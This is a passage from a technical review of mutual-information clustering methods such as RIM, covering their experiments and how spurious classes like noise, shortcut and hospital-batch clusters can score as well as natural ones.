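Ohl and colleagues compared linear and kernel RIM on two concentric rings. Linear RIM had an ARI of −0.003, below the 0.17 or so of k-means. Kernel RIM with a Gaussian kernel and no penalty separated the rings perfectly, with an ARI of 1.000. They acknowledge that they chose the kernel knowing the shape of the clusters, which someone exploring new data would not know.

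### Classes of unequal size

The label entropy is highest when all classes have the same share of the data, which is often untrue. Gomes and colleagues rewrite it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

label entropy = ln K − KL(p̄ ‖ U)

U is the uniform distribution over the K classes. Since ln K is constant, rewarding label entropy is the same as penalising the distance between the average prediction and U. Anyone who expects other class proportions can replace U with another distribution D. One suggested choice is a power law, with a few large classes and many small ones.

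Suppose that 90% of the examples belong to one class and 10% to the other. With the uniform prior, a classifier that finds this split incurs a penalty of 0.368 nats compared with an even split. With the prior D = (0.9, 0.1), the true split has no penalty and the even split has a penalty of 0.511 nats. But the correct D is information about the labels, and a wrong D would steer the classifier away from the true split, as the uniform prior does here.

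It is less clear how much the prior matters in practice. The most direct test is of a related method, in *Information-Maximization Clustering based on Squared-Loss Mutual Information*. Sugiyama, Yamada and colleagues (2011) ran their algorithm on four artificial datasets with unequal classes, using either the true proportions or uniform ones as the prior. The difference in ARI over 100 runs was negligible. But in their algorithm the prior only rescales the scores at the end, when each example receives its class, whereas in RIM it affects every step of training. In the same paper, a RIM-type method lost accuracy as the classes became unequal. On the task of distinguishing walking, running and standing up from an iPod touch's motion-sensor data, its ARI fell from 0.57 with equal classes to 0.40 with one class four times as large as each of the others. K-means stayed at 0.48 or 0.49. The RIM-type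 method's standard deviation between runs was about 0.2, so the decline is suggestive at best.

### The original experiments

Gomes and colleagues compared kernel RIM with spectral clustering, maximum-margin clustering, and k-means with the same kernel. Spectral clustering runs k-means on coordinates derived from a graph of similarities. Maximum-margin clustering searches for the split with the widest gap. It can only divide a group in two, so they applied it repeatedly to get 2, 4, 8 or more clusters. For RIM, they changed the number of clusters indirectly by varying λ.

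**Photographs.** The experiment used 350 images from each of four categories of the Caltech-256 collection (faces, motorbikes, aeroplanes and T-shirts), 1,400 in total, with a kernel that compares image features at several spatial scales. RIM matched the labels best when it found four clusters, which was the best result of any method. It beat spectral and maximum-margin clustering at every number of clusters, and it beat k-means at four to eight clusters and was comparable to it elsewhere. A RIM run took about 110 seconds, compared with 38 for spectral clustering.

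The D and D dataset has 1,178 protein structures as graphs, labelled by whether they are enzymes. NCI109 has 4,127 compounds from the anti-cancer screen. RIM again beat spectral and maximum-margin clustering at every setting and came closest to the labels overall, with two clusters on D and D and five on NCI109. It beat k-means only when the number of clusters was small. However, all of these clusterings agree poorly with the labels. In the published plots the ARI stays below 0.2 on D and D and below 0.06 on NCI109, so the ranking of the methods there is weak evidence that any of them found the chemical distinction.

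**Nerve signals.** The largest dataset held 319,209 electrical waveforms, recorded by four neighbouring electrodes in the hippocampus of a moving rat. Each waveform has 38 measurements from each electrode, 152 in total. Gomes and colleagues used linear RIM; a kernel would have required comparing about 100 billion pairs of waveforms. They started with 100 classes and set λ to 4/N. After 12 minutes, 33 classes remained. The recordings have no labels, so the number 33 cannot be checked, and a different λ would have given a different number. They present the result as an aid to exploration. The waveforms within a cluster look alike, and ranking waveforms by the entropy of their predictions picks out unusual ones.

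Gomes and colleagues also trained on the mutual information and the penalty together with the log-likelihood of a few labelled photographs. On the Caltech images, this version classified the unlabelled pictures more accurately than Grandvalet and Bengio's method, which does not reward evenly sized classes. They take this as a sign that prior knowledge of class sizes helps. The dataset matched their uniform prior exactly, since every category had 350 images.

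### Other forms of the objective

*Kernelized Infomax Clustering*, by Agakov and Barber, combined mutual information with kernels before RIM. Their classifier resembles Bridle's reference-point network, except that each class also has its own spread and constant. Instead of a complexity penalty, they rely on the classifier's form, which favours putting examples near the same point in the same class. The factor ln(pₖᵢ / p̄ₖ) − Dᵢ from RIM's gradient also appears in theirs, where it weights what would otherwise be the update for a Gaussian mixture.

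Agakov and Barber also train the kernel to increase the mutual information. In a demonstration with three clusters, this raised the mutual information from 1.03 to 1.10 nats, almost exactly the maximum of ln 3. They judge the clusters by eye, from pictures. In one, their method divides 70 points along a spiral into three continuous stretches, while k-means groups points from different turns. For one set of points in the shape of letters, they describe their clusters as "arguably more anthropomorphically appealing".

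Sugiyama and colleagues changed the measure of information in order to avoid local maxima. Ordinary mutual information averages the logarithm of the ratio p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)). Their squared-loss version takes half the average squared distance of this ratio from 1:

½ ∫ Σ_y p(x) p(y) [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) − 1]² dx

Like mutual information, squared-loss mutual information is zero only if the class and the input are independent. If the class probabilities are weighted sums of kernels, maximising it for each class becomes an eigenvector problem with an exact solution. Requiring the solutions to be orthogonal keeps all classes from receiving the same eigenvector.

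Their comparison included a RIM-type method, built partly on code from one of RIM's authors. They initialised it with a spectral clustering and gave it the true number of classes, so the comparison does not test RIM's way of finding that number. On artificial data, the method worked for separate blobs and for a blob inside a circle, but it got stuck in poor local maxima on two interlocking spirals and on a dense cloud inside a wide one. The table gives the average ARI over 100 runs on five of the six real datasets, with equal class sizes.

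| Data | Examples | Classes | K-means | RIM-type method | Squared-loss version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5,000 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Faces of ten people | 100 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup documents | 700 | 7 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Meanings of the word "interest" | 300 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Motion sensor | 300 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The RIM-type method was clearly better than k-means on digits but no better on text, where the labels are topics or word meanings and the features are mostly word counts. On digits, the squared-loss version did as well as the RIM-type method and took 360 seconds instead of 3,632, including the time to choose the kernel's settings.

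### Turtle shell clustering

In *Turtle Shell Clustering*, Neal, McNicholas and White (2026) extend RIM by keeping its objective and replacing its classifier. They object that RIM's linear classifier cannot draw curved boundaries. Citing earlier research on kernel clustering, they expect the kernel version to do badly too, because many datasets have both dense and sparse regions. Their example is data from flow cytometry, which measures the properties of individual cells, often tens of thousands at a time. Researchers commonly sort the cells by drawing boundaries by hand, and two people can get different results from the same sample.

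Their classifier describes each class as a blend of a Gaussian cloud and a uniform box, and derives the class probabilities from Bayes' theorem. The boundaries can then curve, and the box absorbs noise and dense patches that a Gaussian fits badly. Although this is a generative description, Neal and colleagues train it to maximise mutual information instead of the likelihood of the data. They subtract two penalties:

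- −λ₁ Σₖ ln τₖ, where τₖ is the share of class k in the mixture. It grows without limit as a share approaches zero.
- λ₂ times the squared distance between the centre of the Gaussian and the centre of the box, summed over classes and scaled by the shape of each cloud. Without it, the two parts of one class could drift apart and cover two separate groups.

RIM does not penalise empty classes, but this method heavily penalises a class with a tiny share of the examples, so it needs other ways to reduce the number of classes. It deletes any class that falls below a minimum size, such as 1% of the examples. It also takes the class with the most uncertain members, finds the class with the most similar predicted probabilities, and merges the two if this improves the average silhouette. The starting classes come from a graph that links each example to its nearest neighbours.

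Simulations compared the method with Gaussian mixtures that used a standard statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters. In one test, the data formed two crosses, each made of two elongated clouds, and two separate clouds. The new method found four clusters in 246 of 250 datasets, which is correct only if each cross counts as one cluster. The mixtures most often found six, the number of Gaussians that generated the data. When 50 scattered outliers were added to 300 points from three clouds, the new method found three clusters in 238 of 250 datasets and the mixtures in none.

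The turtle shell method had the highest ARI, or tied for it, on six of twelve real datasets. On breast cancer measurements it found two clusters with an ARI of 0.78, against 0.49 for the best competitor. It did worse than the mixtures on thyroid data, with 0.58 against 0.89. On each of the two flow cytometry datasets it came second to the specialised program whose developers had introduced or first analysed that dataset.

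These figures have two weaknesses as evidence about RIM. The comparison includes neither linear nor kernel RIM, so the criticism of kernels remains a prediction. And for every method with a tunable setting, Neal and colleagues tried several values and reported the one with the best ARI, which requires labels. The choice of internal score also made a large difference on a dataset of measurements from three varieties of wheat seed. Their method produced a three-cluster solution for some values of λ₁ and λ₂, but another solution, with an ARI of 0.55, had a better silhouette score. When they used a density-based score instead, the three-cluster solution scored best, and the ARI rose to 0.78.

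## What counts as a spurious class when there are no labels

In supervised learning, a correlation is spurious relative to a label. If most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, a classifier can get most labels right by recognising grass. The correlation between grass and cows is spurious because the correct label for a photograph of a cow on a beach is still "cow".

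Without labels, a class of pictures with grass in them is not an error. The classifier has divided the pictures confidently and evenly, which is all that mutual information rewards. Calling the class spurious requires another standard, which could be the user's purpose, whether the class persists in new data, or whether it is stable under irrelevant changes to the input.

### The user's purpose

On the simplest view, a class is spurious if it is not the kind of class the user was looking for. *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (2023) describes Clevr-4, a set of artificial images with four equally valid groupings: texture, shape, colour and number of objects. Each grouping has ten classes, and knowing an image's class in one reveals almost nothing about its class in the others. Each grouping also divides the images roughly evenly, so a classifier that sorts perfectly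 by any of them gets close to the maximum mutual information of ln 10 = 2.30 nats. The classes in any one grouping are spurious for a user who wants a different grouping, as the colour classes are for a user who wants shapes.

The same ambiguity exists in real pictures. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2024) clustered 30,000 artworks, each labelled by the object shown and by art form (cartoon, origami, graffiti and so on). It used adjusted mutual information (AMI), a version of NMI that corrects for chance, to measure how well the clusters matched each set of labels. Features from a network trained with labels gave clusters with an AMI of 34% for objects and 19% for art forms. Features from the same network design, trained without labels by a method called DINO, gave 18% and 24%.

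The weakness of this standard is that many users cannot state their purpose precisely. Gomes and colleagues had no particular classes in mind when they sorted their nerve signals. *Combining pretrained CNN feature extractors to enhance clustering of complex natural images* (2021) aims for the grouping that people would make, but describes this as hard to define and uses existing labels instead.

### Persistence in new data

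Persistence can be tested without labels by training two classifiers on separate halves of the data and checking whether they group a third set of examples in the same way. This exposes classes that depend on the particular sample or starting point. Bridle and colleagues, for example, obtained ten regions from a single round cloud. The cloud looks much the same from every direction, so another run could rotate the regions and group the same points differently.

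Incidental features pass the test easily if they are common. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) combined 2,597 COVID-free chest X-rays from one archive with 535 from a second collection that included COVID-19 cases. They described the images with features from PubMedCLIP, a pretrained medical network. Pairs of COVID-19 images were rated similar largely because both had text annotations. A classifier trained on these features had a class-balanced accuracy of 88.6% on test images from the same sources, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-free images in the second collection. The experiment studied similarity rather than clusters, but a class of annotated X-rays would persist as long as new images came from the same archives.

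In such cases, the link between the class and the category usually fails to carry over to new data. A classifier that has learned to recognise grass will still recognise it in any new collection, but finding out that the cows there are on beaches requires labels.

### Irrelevant changes to the input

Ji, Henriques and Vedaldi, in *Invariant Information Clustering for Unsupervised Image Classification and Segmentation*, list changes that are likely to leave an image's content intact, including scaling, skewing, rotation, flipping, and changes of contrast and colour. If such a change moves an image to another class, the class probably depends on something irrelevant.

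This test also needs no labels, but somebody has to write the list, and the list depends on the purpose. Changing the colour of a handwritten digit is harmless, while changing the colour of a tomato may hide whether it is ripe. Small rotations of a digit are harmless too, but half a turn makes a 6 into a 9.

The list may also omit the change that matters. Kauffmann's group tested a detector of factory defects that compares each image, pixel by pixel, with images of defect-free products. Switching to a better image-resizing algorithm, a change few users would have thought to list, raised the share of defects the detector missed from 4% to 26%. The detector had relied partly on fine pixel detail that the new algorithm smoothed away.

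### Digits by slant, animals by background, scans by hospital

| Grouping | Spurious for | Useful for | Persistence | Irrelevant changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits by slant | Reading the digits | Studying handwriting | Passes | Fails if the list includes skewing |
| Animals by background | Naming the species | Mapping habitats | Passes | Fails if the list includes swapping backgrounds |
| Scans by hospital | Diagnosis | Checking equipment | Passes at the same hospitals | Fails only if someone can imitate another hospital's processing |

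The hospital case is the hardest. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, measured it by running k-means on small patches from five microscope slides of breast tissue from three studies. With features from UNI2-h, a widely used pathology network, each study's slides had their own clusters and shared almost none with the others. Features built from written descriptions of the tissue gave clusters of cancer, connective tissue and fat that ran across all the studies, so the slides did contain medical categories that clustering could find.

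A test with labels showed how strong the hospital signal was. Zhang and colleagues trained tumour detectors on patches in which all the normal tissue came from one Dutch hospital and all the tumours from another, then tested them with the hospitals reversed. They measured the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random tumour patch above a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC of the existing pathology networks fell to nearly zero, so the detectors had learned to tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly. Standardising the stain colours only partly fixed this, presumably because the hospitals' patches differ in more than colour.

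This happens in more than one network. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared ten pathology foundation models, and in nine of them the medical centre influenced which patches were close neighbours more than the cancer type did. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) also found distinct hospital signatures that can lead to wrong diagnoses.

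Only the purpose standard gives the expected result in all three cases, so a class is spurious if the objective rewards it but it does not match the categories the user wants. Another user may need the same class. The other two standards are better understood as tests that can catch some spurious classes when there are no labels.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

One might still hope for a neutral definition of a good clustering that would make the user's purpose unnecessary. The best-known result against this hope is that of Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*. He considers functions that take the distances between points and return a division of the points into clusters, and asks for three properties:

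- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number leaves the clusters unchanged.
- Richness: every possible division of the points is the result for some set of distances.
- Consistency: the clusters stay the same if points within a cluster move closer together and points in different clusters move further apart.

No clustering function has all three properties. By richness, the function must put every point in its own cluster for some set of distances A, and all the points in one cluster for another set B. Shrinking all the distances in A by the same factor, until each is smaller than the corresponding distance in B, leaves every point in its own cluster by scale invariance. Lengthening each distance until it equals the one in B also leaves the clusters unchanged, by consistency, because every pair of points is in different clusters. The function must therefore put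 every point in its own cluster for B, which contradicts the choice of B.

*How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) notes that any two of the properties are compatible, so giving up one removes the contradiction. RIM with a linear classifier gives up scale invariance, because its penalty can merge two groups that RIM would separate if all distances were larger. A method with a fixed number of classes gives up richness.

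Others have changed the requirements. *High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* (2022) surveys proposals to write axioms for clustering quality instead of clustering methods, or to use the axioms to sort methods into types. Consistency is the most disputed property. If the points in a cluster contract into two tight clumps, consistency still requires one cluster, although two would look more natural. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (2026) proves that a method can satisfy all three axioms if it produces a tree of nested clusters instead of a single division.

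Ohl and colleagues cite the theorem alongside the saying that clustering is partly "in the eye of the beholder". The theorem supports only a weak version of that claim, because it proves that three particular requirements cannot all be met, not that all groupings are equally good. It also doesn't concern what the groups mean, so a method that met all three requirements could still sort digits by slant. Datasets like Clevr-4, where several groupings are equally clear, provide a stronger argument for relying on the user's purpose.

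### Five ways to miss the intended classes

| Outcome | What the classes contain | Mutual information | How a user might notice without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | All or most examples are in one class | Near zero | Count the examples in each class |
| Fragmentation | One category takes up several classes | Can be high | Compare classes that look alike |
| Arbitrary split | Members of a class have no distinguishing feature in common | Can be at the maximum | Retrain and see whether the groups change |
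| Noise class | Members share a corruption, such as stray dots | Can be close to the maximum | Look at the members |
| Shortcut class | Members share an incidental feature, such as colour | Can be at the maximum | Alter the feature and see whether the class changes |

Collapse is a failure but not a spurious class in the sense defined above, because mutual information does not reward it. Whether fragmentation counts as an error is often a matter of taste. Sevens with and without a crossbar are different shapes, and a user can merge the two classes afterwards. Lowe and colleagues let an algorithm choose the number of clusters for images of the ten handwritten digits. It found between 11 and 103, depending on which pretrained network supplied the features, and they point out that some of the extra clusters may be real subclasses.

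That leaves the arbitrary split, the noise class and the shortcut class as spurious in the strict sense. Noise and shortcut classes can overlap, since a corruption that affects half the pictures is also an easy feature to sort by.

### The noise classes in MNIST

The most cited example of a noise class comes from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Springenberg noticed that a classifier can separate MNIST neatly into ten classes by using two or three of them for common noise patterns and merging several digits. The example illustrates his warning that RIM, entropy minimisation and the method of Bridle and colleagues are prone to overfitting to spurious correlations.

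The evidence is thin because the observation comes from a one-sentence footnote about preliminary experiments. The footnote omits the accuracy, the number of runs, pictures of the noise classes, and the objective and network that produced them. It shows that such a solution exists, but not how often training finds it.

An example shows how much such a solution could lower accuracy. Suppose the ten digits are equally common, and three classes each take a tenth of the pictures according to their noise pattern, with all digits equally represented. The other seven classes divide the remaining pictures by digit, with four classes taking one digit each and three taking two each. If the classifier is certain about every picture, its mutual information is 2.26 nats, compared with 2.30 for a perfect sorting by digit, but its one-to-one matching accuracy is only 52%.

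Lowry, Breto and colleagues (2026), in *MRI-based patient selection for active surveillance in prostate cancer using U-Found*, found a more recent example of a noise class. They trained a network without labels on magnetic resonance images of the prostate, then ran k-means with twelve clusters on its features for 22,290 image slices. One cluster, far from the others, contained slices distorted by noise. They identified it by looking at the five images nearest to its centre, which does not show how pure the cluster is. The method was not information maximisation, so the result does not confirm the footnote, but it shows that noise can be distinctive enough to form its own cluster. They welcomed this "garbage collection" cluster as a way to filter out bad images.

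### Classes that follow colour, texture or magnification

Shortcut classes are better documented. *SCAN* attributes them partly to learning features and clusters at the same time. Early in training, the network cannot yet recognise objects, so the clusters can settle on colour, texture or contrast. Ji's group, who also train by maximising mutual information, applied a Sobel filter, which keeps edges and discards most colour, to discourage clustering by "trivial cues such as colour". Colour clusters were therefore a practical problem, though this does not establish how common they were. Some errors remained, such as a deer whose coat resembled a cat's.

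*DualToken* (2025) shows that the depth of the layer matters as well as timing. It ran k-means with 1,000 clusters on the ImageNet validation photographs, using features from two layers of the same pretrained network, SigLIP. Features from the 6th layer grouped the photographs by colour and texture, with one cluster of scaly surfaces and others that were mostly red or mostly blue. Features from the 26th layer mostly grouped them by content.

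Lowe's team clustered microscope images of breast tumours taken at four magnifications. With the DINO features, the AMI was 35% for magnification, 22% for the eight tumour types and 14% for malignancy. The malignancy figure is low partly because malignancy has only two values and there were many more clusters. Tumour type has more values than magnification, so comparing those two is not biased in magnification's favour, and magnification still had the higher AMI for nearly every network.

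Lowe and colleagues also clustered photographs of house numbers, labelled by the digit in the centre. By eye, the clusters followed the colour and font of the digits more than their value, and the AMI was very low. Yet the silhouette scores were about as good as on other datasets. Across their 26 datasets, high silhouette scores tended to go with high AMI, and they recommend the silhouette score as a substitute for AMI when there are no labels. On the house numbers, a user who followed that advice would have had no warning that the clusters did not match the digits.

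## Why an arbitrary split can score as well as a natural one

Arbitrary splits, noise classes and shortcut classes can all reach the highest possible mutual information, because the formula contains nothing about what the examples look like. The argument has four steps:

1. Mutual information depends only on the classifier's predictions.
2. Every confident and balanced assignment of the examples to K classes reaches its maximum, ln K.
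3. A flexible classifier can produce a very large number of such assignments.
4. Maximising mutual information therefore cannot pick out the natural one.

The first two steps are mathematical facts. The third depends on the classifier, and it is where the argument can be attacked.

### Any balanced split reaches the maximum

We compute the mutual information from N lists of K probabilities, without using the pictures themselves. If we shuffle the eight predictions from the digit example among the pictures, the average prediction and the average entropy stay the same, so the mutual information is still 0.368 nats.

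Corduneanu and Jaakkola pointed out in *On Information Regularization* (2012, but dating from the early 2000s) that if we cut a continuous input space into small regions of equal probability and shuffle the predictions among them, the mutual information does not change, however jagged the boundary becomes. Their semi-supervised method deals with this by measuring information inside each small region separately, which penalises predictions that change quickly where examples are dense.

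*Demystifying Information-Theoretic Clustering* (Ver Steeg, Galstyan and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the problem with a histogram that has two groups of bars separated by a gap. Reordering the bars can close the gap without changing any information-theoretic quantity, so no such quantity can locate the gap.

A classifier reaches the maximum of ln K exactly when its conditional entropy is zero and its label entropy is ln K, meaning it is certain about every example and puts equally many in each class.

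Mutual information is also a convex function of the predictions, so a mixture of two classifiers never scores higher than the better of the two. Suppose we average the predictions of two classifiers that are always certain, one sorting the eight pictures by digit and the other by speckle. The clean 0s and the speckled 1s keep a certain prediction, the other four pictures get (0.5, 0.5), and the mutual information drops from 0.693 to 0.347. Geiger and Amjad (2016), in *Hard Clusters Maximize Mutual Information*, use convexity to show that all-or-nothing assignments are optimal in several related clustering problems. In training, the balanced splits are therefore separate peaks, and small uphill steps cannot take a classifier from the speckle split to the digit split.

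Bridle and colleagues warned about arbitrary groups of equal size, calling such a solution "one of many global maxima". They added that the meaning of a "natural" partition is ill-defined.

There are many of these maxima. Eight pictures can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. One is the split by digit, 16 put two pictures on the wrong side, and the other 18 have a matching accuracy of 0.50, the lowest possible. The average accuracy over all 35 is 0.63. For 100 points there are about 5 × 10²⁸ equal splits into two groups and about 6 × 10⁸⁵ into ten. Adding two more points multiplies the number of equal two-way splits by almost four.

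An arbitrary split can score almost as well as the natural one even when the data have an obvious structure, as in the earlier example of two Gaussian classes centred on −1 and +1. A classifier that has its boundary at x = 0 and is certain on both sides has an accuracy of 84% and a mutual information of 0.693. A classifier that instead puts everything between −1 and +1 in one class and everything outside in the other has a mutual information of 0.692, because its classes hold 47.7% and 52.3% of the examples. Its accuracy is 50%, because each class contains equal numbers from both Gaussians. *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering* proves that the difference in mutual information is, in general, ln 2 minus the entropy of the share of examples between the two centres. The difference goes to zero as the Gaussians move apart and this share approaches one half.

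### When the natural split scores lower

The natural split can at best tie, and it scores lower than an equal split if the natural classes are unequal in size. Ver Steeg and colleagues consider examples on a line that form two solid blocks with a gap between them. If one block holds a third of the examples, a split at the gap has a mutual information of 0.637 nats, while a split through the larger block that leaves half of the examples on each side has 0.693 nats.

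Ver Steeg and colleagues conclude that methods based on mutual information had worked because of estimation error on small and nearly balanced datasets, and that more data would make their results worse. The methods they examined estimate mutual information from the distances between neighbouring points, and these estimates are uncertain near a boundary. A boundary in a gap has few points near it, so its estimated conditional entropy is lower. With few examples, this advantage outweighs the imbalance between the classes, and the natural split scores higher. With more examples, a smaller share of them lies near any boundary, so the advantage shrinks and the equal split scores higher.

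Something similar holds for a softmax classifier, with the penalty on the weights in the place of the estimation error. Suppose the logit is w(x − b), so the boundary is at b and the classifier becomes steeper as w grows. An example at distance t from the boundary has a logit of size wt. If the density f of examples is roughly constant around b, the conditional entropy is f/w times the area under the curve of entropy against logit. That area is π²/3, or 3.29:

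conditional entropy ≈ 3.29 f / w

At a given w, the average entropy of the predictions is higher for a boundary in a dense region than for one in a gap, but both entropies fall to zero as w grows. The penalty, λw²/2 for two classes, keeps w from growing without limit. The table gives the highest value of the RIM objective for each boundary, using blocks of width 1 and 2 separated by a gap of 0.5.

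| λ | Boundary in the gap | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 0.0001 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.00001 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The natural split scores higher only if λ is above about 0.0001. For the nerve signals, Gomes and colleagues set λ to 4/N, which shrinks as the dataset grows. With that rule, the two splits of these blocks would tie at about 40,000 examples, and the equal split would score higher on larger datasets.

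### A free parameter for every example

A classifier with no structure can produce any balanced split of the data. *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering* tested such a model on 100 points from three Gaussian clouds in the plane. The model stored three probabilities for each point, and nothing connected these to the point's position. Training to maximise mutual information divided the points about evenly into three classes unrelated to the clouds. The same model found the three clouds when the objective also used the distances between points.

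With two classes, the gradient of mutual information pushes each logit away from the logit of the average prediction. If each example has its own free logit, all the logits follow this same rule, so with small steps their order never changes. Class 1 ends up with the examples whose random initial logits were highest.

With three classes and 100 points, the most even division is 34, 33 and 33. Its mutual information is 1.0985 nats, just below ln 3, and about 2 × 10⁴⁵ divisions share that value. The experiment therefore illustrates an outcome that was certain in advance. Ohl and colleagues point out that such a model also cannot classify a new example, because it has no parameters for that example.

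Real classifiers compute their predictions from the input, so the experiment applies to them only if they can divide the data about as freely. A straight line in the plane can produce at most 4,951 of the roughly 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide 100 points into two groups. But the restriction disappears as features are added, and with 99 features per example, a linear classifier can produce every division of 100 points, unless the points are specially arranged, for example with duplicates.

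Large networks are at the other extreme. In *Task Discovery*, Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022) randomly labelled 45,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on them. It fitted every label within 100 passes through the data. The number of ways to split a dataset of this size into two equal halves has more than 13,500 digits, and the network can apparently represent a typical one of these splits.

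A model that can represent an arbitrary split will not necessarily arrive at one. Kernel RIM with a Gaussian kernel can also produce any division of distinct points, yet it separated the two concentric rings perfectly without a penalty. When networks were trained on MNIST with plain mutual information, one with a single hidden layer reached an ARI of 0.320, not far below the 0.367 of k-means, while a small convolutional network (LeNet-5) reached 0.138. A random split would score about 0, so both networks' clusters partly matched the digits. On CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 reached 0.026 and ResNet-18 only 0.008. *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering*, which reports these figures, suggests that ResNet-18 can draw any boundary and so behaves like the model with free parameters. But the ARI would also be near zero if the network had sorted the photographs by something systematic,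 such as background colour.

### Straight boundaries and wide gaps

For linear classifiers, the penalty favours the allowed split with the widest gap as λ approaches zero. The proof uses the fact that, far from the boundary, an example's entropy shrinks exponentially with its distance times the size of the weights. If the weights are large, the nearest example therefore accounts for almost all of the conditional entropy, and the best way to lower this entropy is to move the boundary away from that example.

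Zhang and Boykov extend the older result for logistic regression to unlabelled data by treating the classifier's most probable class as the label. Their theorem covers a family of entropies as well as the usual one. It also extends to more than two classes, but in that case it concerns only the narrowest gap, so it does not constrain boundaries with wider gaps.

The result requires a penalty on the weights, which many later methods leave out of their stated objective. Weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training, can stand in for the penalty, but it often shrinks the constant b too, and its strength may be wrong. It is also unclear whether the guarantee holds when the classifier has to trade balance against confidence, as with the two unequal blocks. In a deep network, the widest gap is between learned features, so the earlier layers can move the examples until a random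 split has a wide gap. Zhang and Boykov illustrate this with a complex model that makes arbitrary clusters even though its last layer is linear.

The disputed claim of an equivalence to soft k-means comes from Jabi, Pedersoli and colleagues (2018), in *Deep clustering*. If they were right, the classifier would look for compact groups instead of wide gaps. Their proof assumes balanced classes and a training method that alternates between assigning soft labels to the examples and fitting the classifier to those labels, and the fit involves the logarithm of the softmax:

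ln p(k | x) = sₖ − ln(exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

Without the second term, the fit is linear in the scores wₖ·x. With balanced classes, we can divide the penalty on ‖wₖ‖² among the examples. Adding ‖x‖², which does not depend on the classifier, then completes the square and gives the squared distance between x and a multiple of wₖ. This is the k-means criterion, with that multiple of wₖ as the centre.

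The second term is the softmax denominator that Zhang and Boykov found missing from the proof. It cannot be dropped, because it makes the predictions add up to one. In their counterexample with elongated groups, they started each method from the other's solution. K-means returned to boundaries halfway between the cluster centres, and the softmax classifier returned to balanced groups with a wide gap between them. This refutes a general equivalence between the two methods, so the margin result is the better guide. Both sides agree that balanced splits do not all score equally under a linear classifier with a penalty.

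### When the penalty favours the speckle

A preference among splits helps the user only if it favours the right split. Suppose we describe each of the eight pictures by two numbers. The first is +1 for a zero and −1 for a one. The second is +3 for a speckled picture and −3 for a clean one, because stray dots change the pixels more than the shape of the digit does.

To give an example a probability of 0.9, the classifier needs a logit of about 2.2. This takes a weight of about 2.2 on the digit feature, but only a third of that on the speckle feature. The penalty is proportional to the squared weight, which is about 4.8 for the digit feature and 0.54 for the speckle feature, so using the digit feature incurs nine times the penalty.

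The penalty also limits how confident the classifier becomes. By the earlier rule for two groups at ±m, it merges the groups once λ reaches m²/4.

| | Sorting by digit | Sorting by speckle |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the feature | 1 | 3 |
| Squared weight for a logit of 2.2 | 4.83 | 0.54 |
| Best objective without a penalty | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Best objective at λ = 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| λ at which the two classes merge | 0.25 | 2.25 |

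Without the penalty, sorting by speckle and sorting by digit score equally. With it, sorting by speckle scores clearly better, and for any λ between 0.25 and 2.25 only the speckle can form classes. The margin result also favours the speckle, since the gap between speckled and clean pictures is 6 and the gap between zeros and ones is 2.

Dividing each feature by its spread would make the splits score equally again, but it would not favour the split by digit. Someone who knew that the digit mattered more could enlarge that feature, but this would build the desired answer into the input. The penalty therefore selects, from many equally good splits, the one along the strongest feature, whatever that feature means.

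### Which labellings networks generalise on

No theorem of this kind covers deep networks, but Atanov and colleagues measured which divisions of a set of images into two classes such networks can learn in a way that carries over to new images. They call any such division a task. For each task, they train two networks on the same labels from different random starting points. The agreement score is the fraction of unseen images that both networks put in the same class. It is 1 if the networks always agree and about 0.5 if they learned nothing general from the labels.

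One experiment compared 20 tasks made from the real CIFAR-10 classes, each splitting the ten classes five against five, with 20 random labellings. The networks fitted both kinds perfectly, but the agreement score was about 0.85 on the real classes and close to 0.5 on the random labellings. The same gap appeared with three network designs. Random labellings are a fair sample of all possible labellings, so tasks with high agreement must be a small minority.

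Networks do not treat all balanced splits alike, which helps unsupervised classification. A network has to memorise a random split picture by picture, but it can express a generalising split as a rule.

Atanov and colleagues searched for other tasks with a high agreement score, using one network to propose the labels. At each step they trained two fresh networks on the proposed labels for 50 updates, measured how well they agreed, and adjusted the proposal to raise the agreement. The search also favoured tasks that differed from one another. It produced 32 tasks with agreement scores about as high as those of the real classes. On average, two of these tasks gave the same label to 51% of the images, where 50% is the minimum, so they were almost entirely unrelated.

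Some of the tasks the search found visibly split the images by colour. In one, the clearest members of one class had blue sky or water, and those of the other were orange. Another task seemed to split the images by background. Most of the real tasks had no close counterpart among those the search found.

Atanov and colleagues also built a task that a person would probably never notice. The label depends only on whether the green value of one fixed pixel is above a threshold, which they chose to make the classes equal in size. The agreement score was 0.98, and a network trained on the task reached 96% test accuracy. Replacing every other pixel with random noise hardly changed the accuracy, while randomising that one pixel reduced it to 50%. A classifier that sorted photographs this way would reach nearly the maximum mutual information, and its classes would carry over to new photographs.

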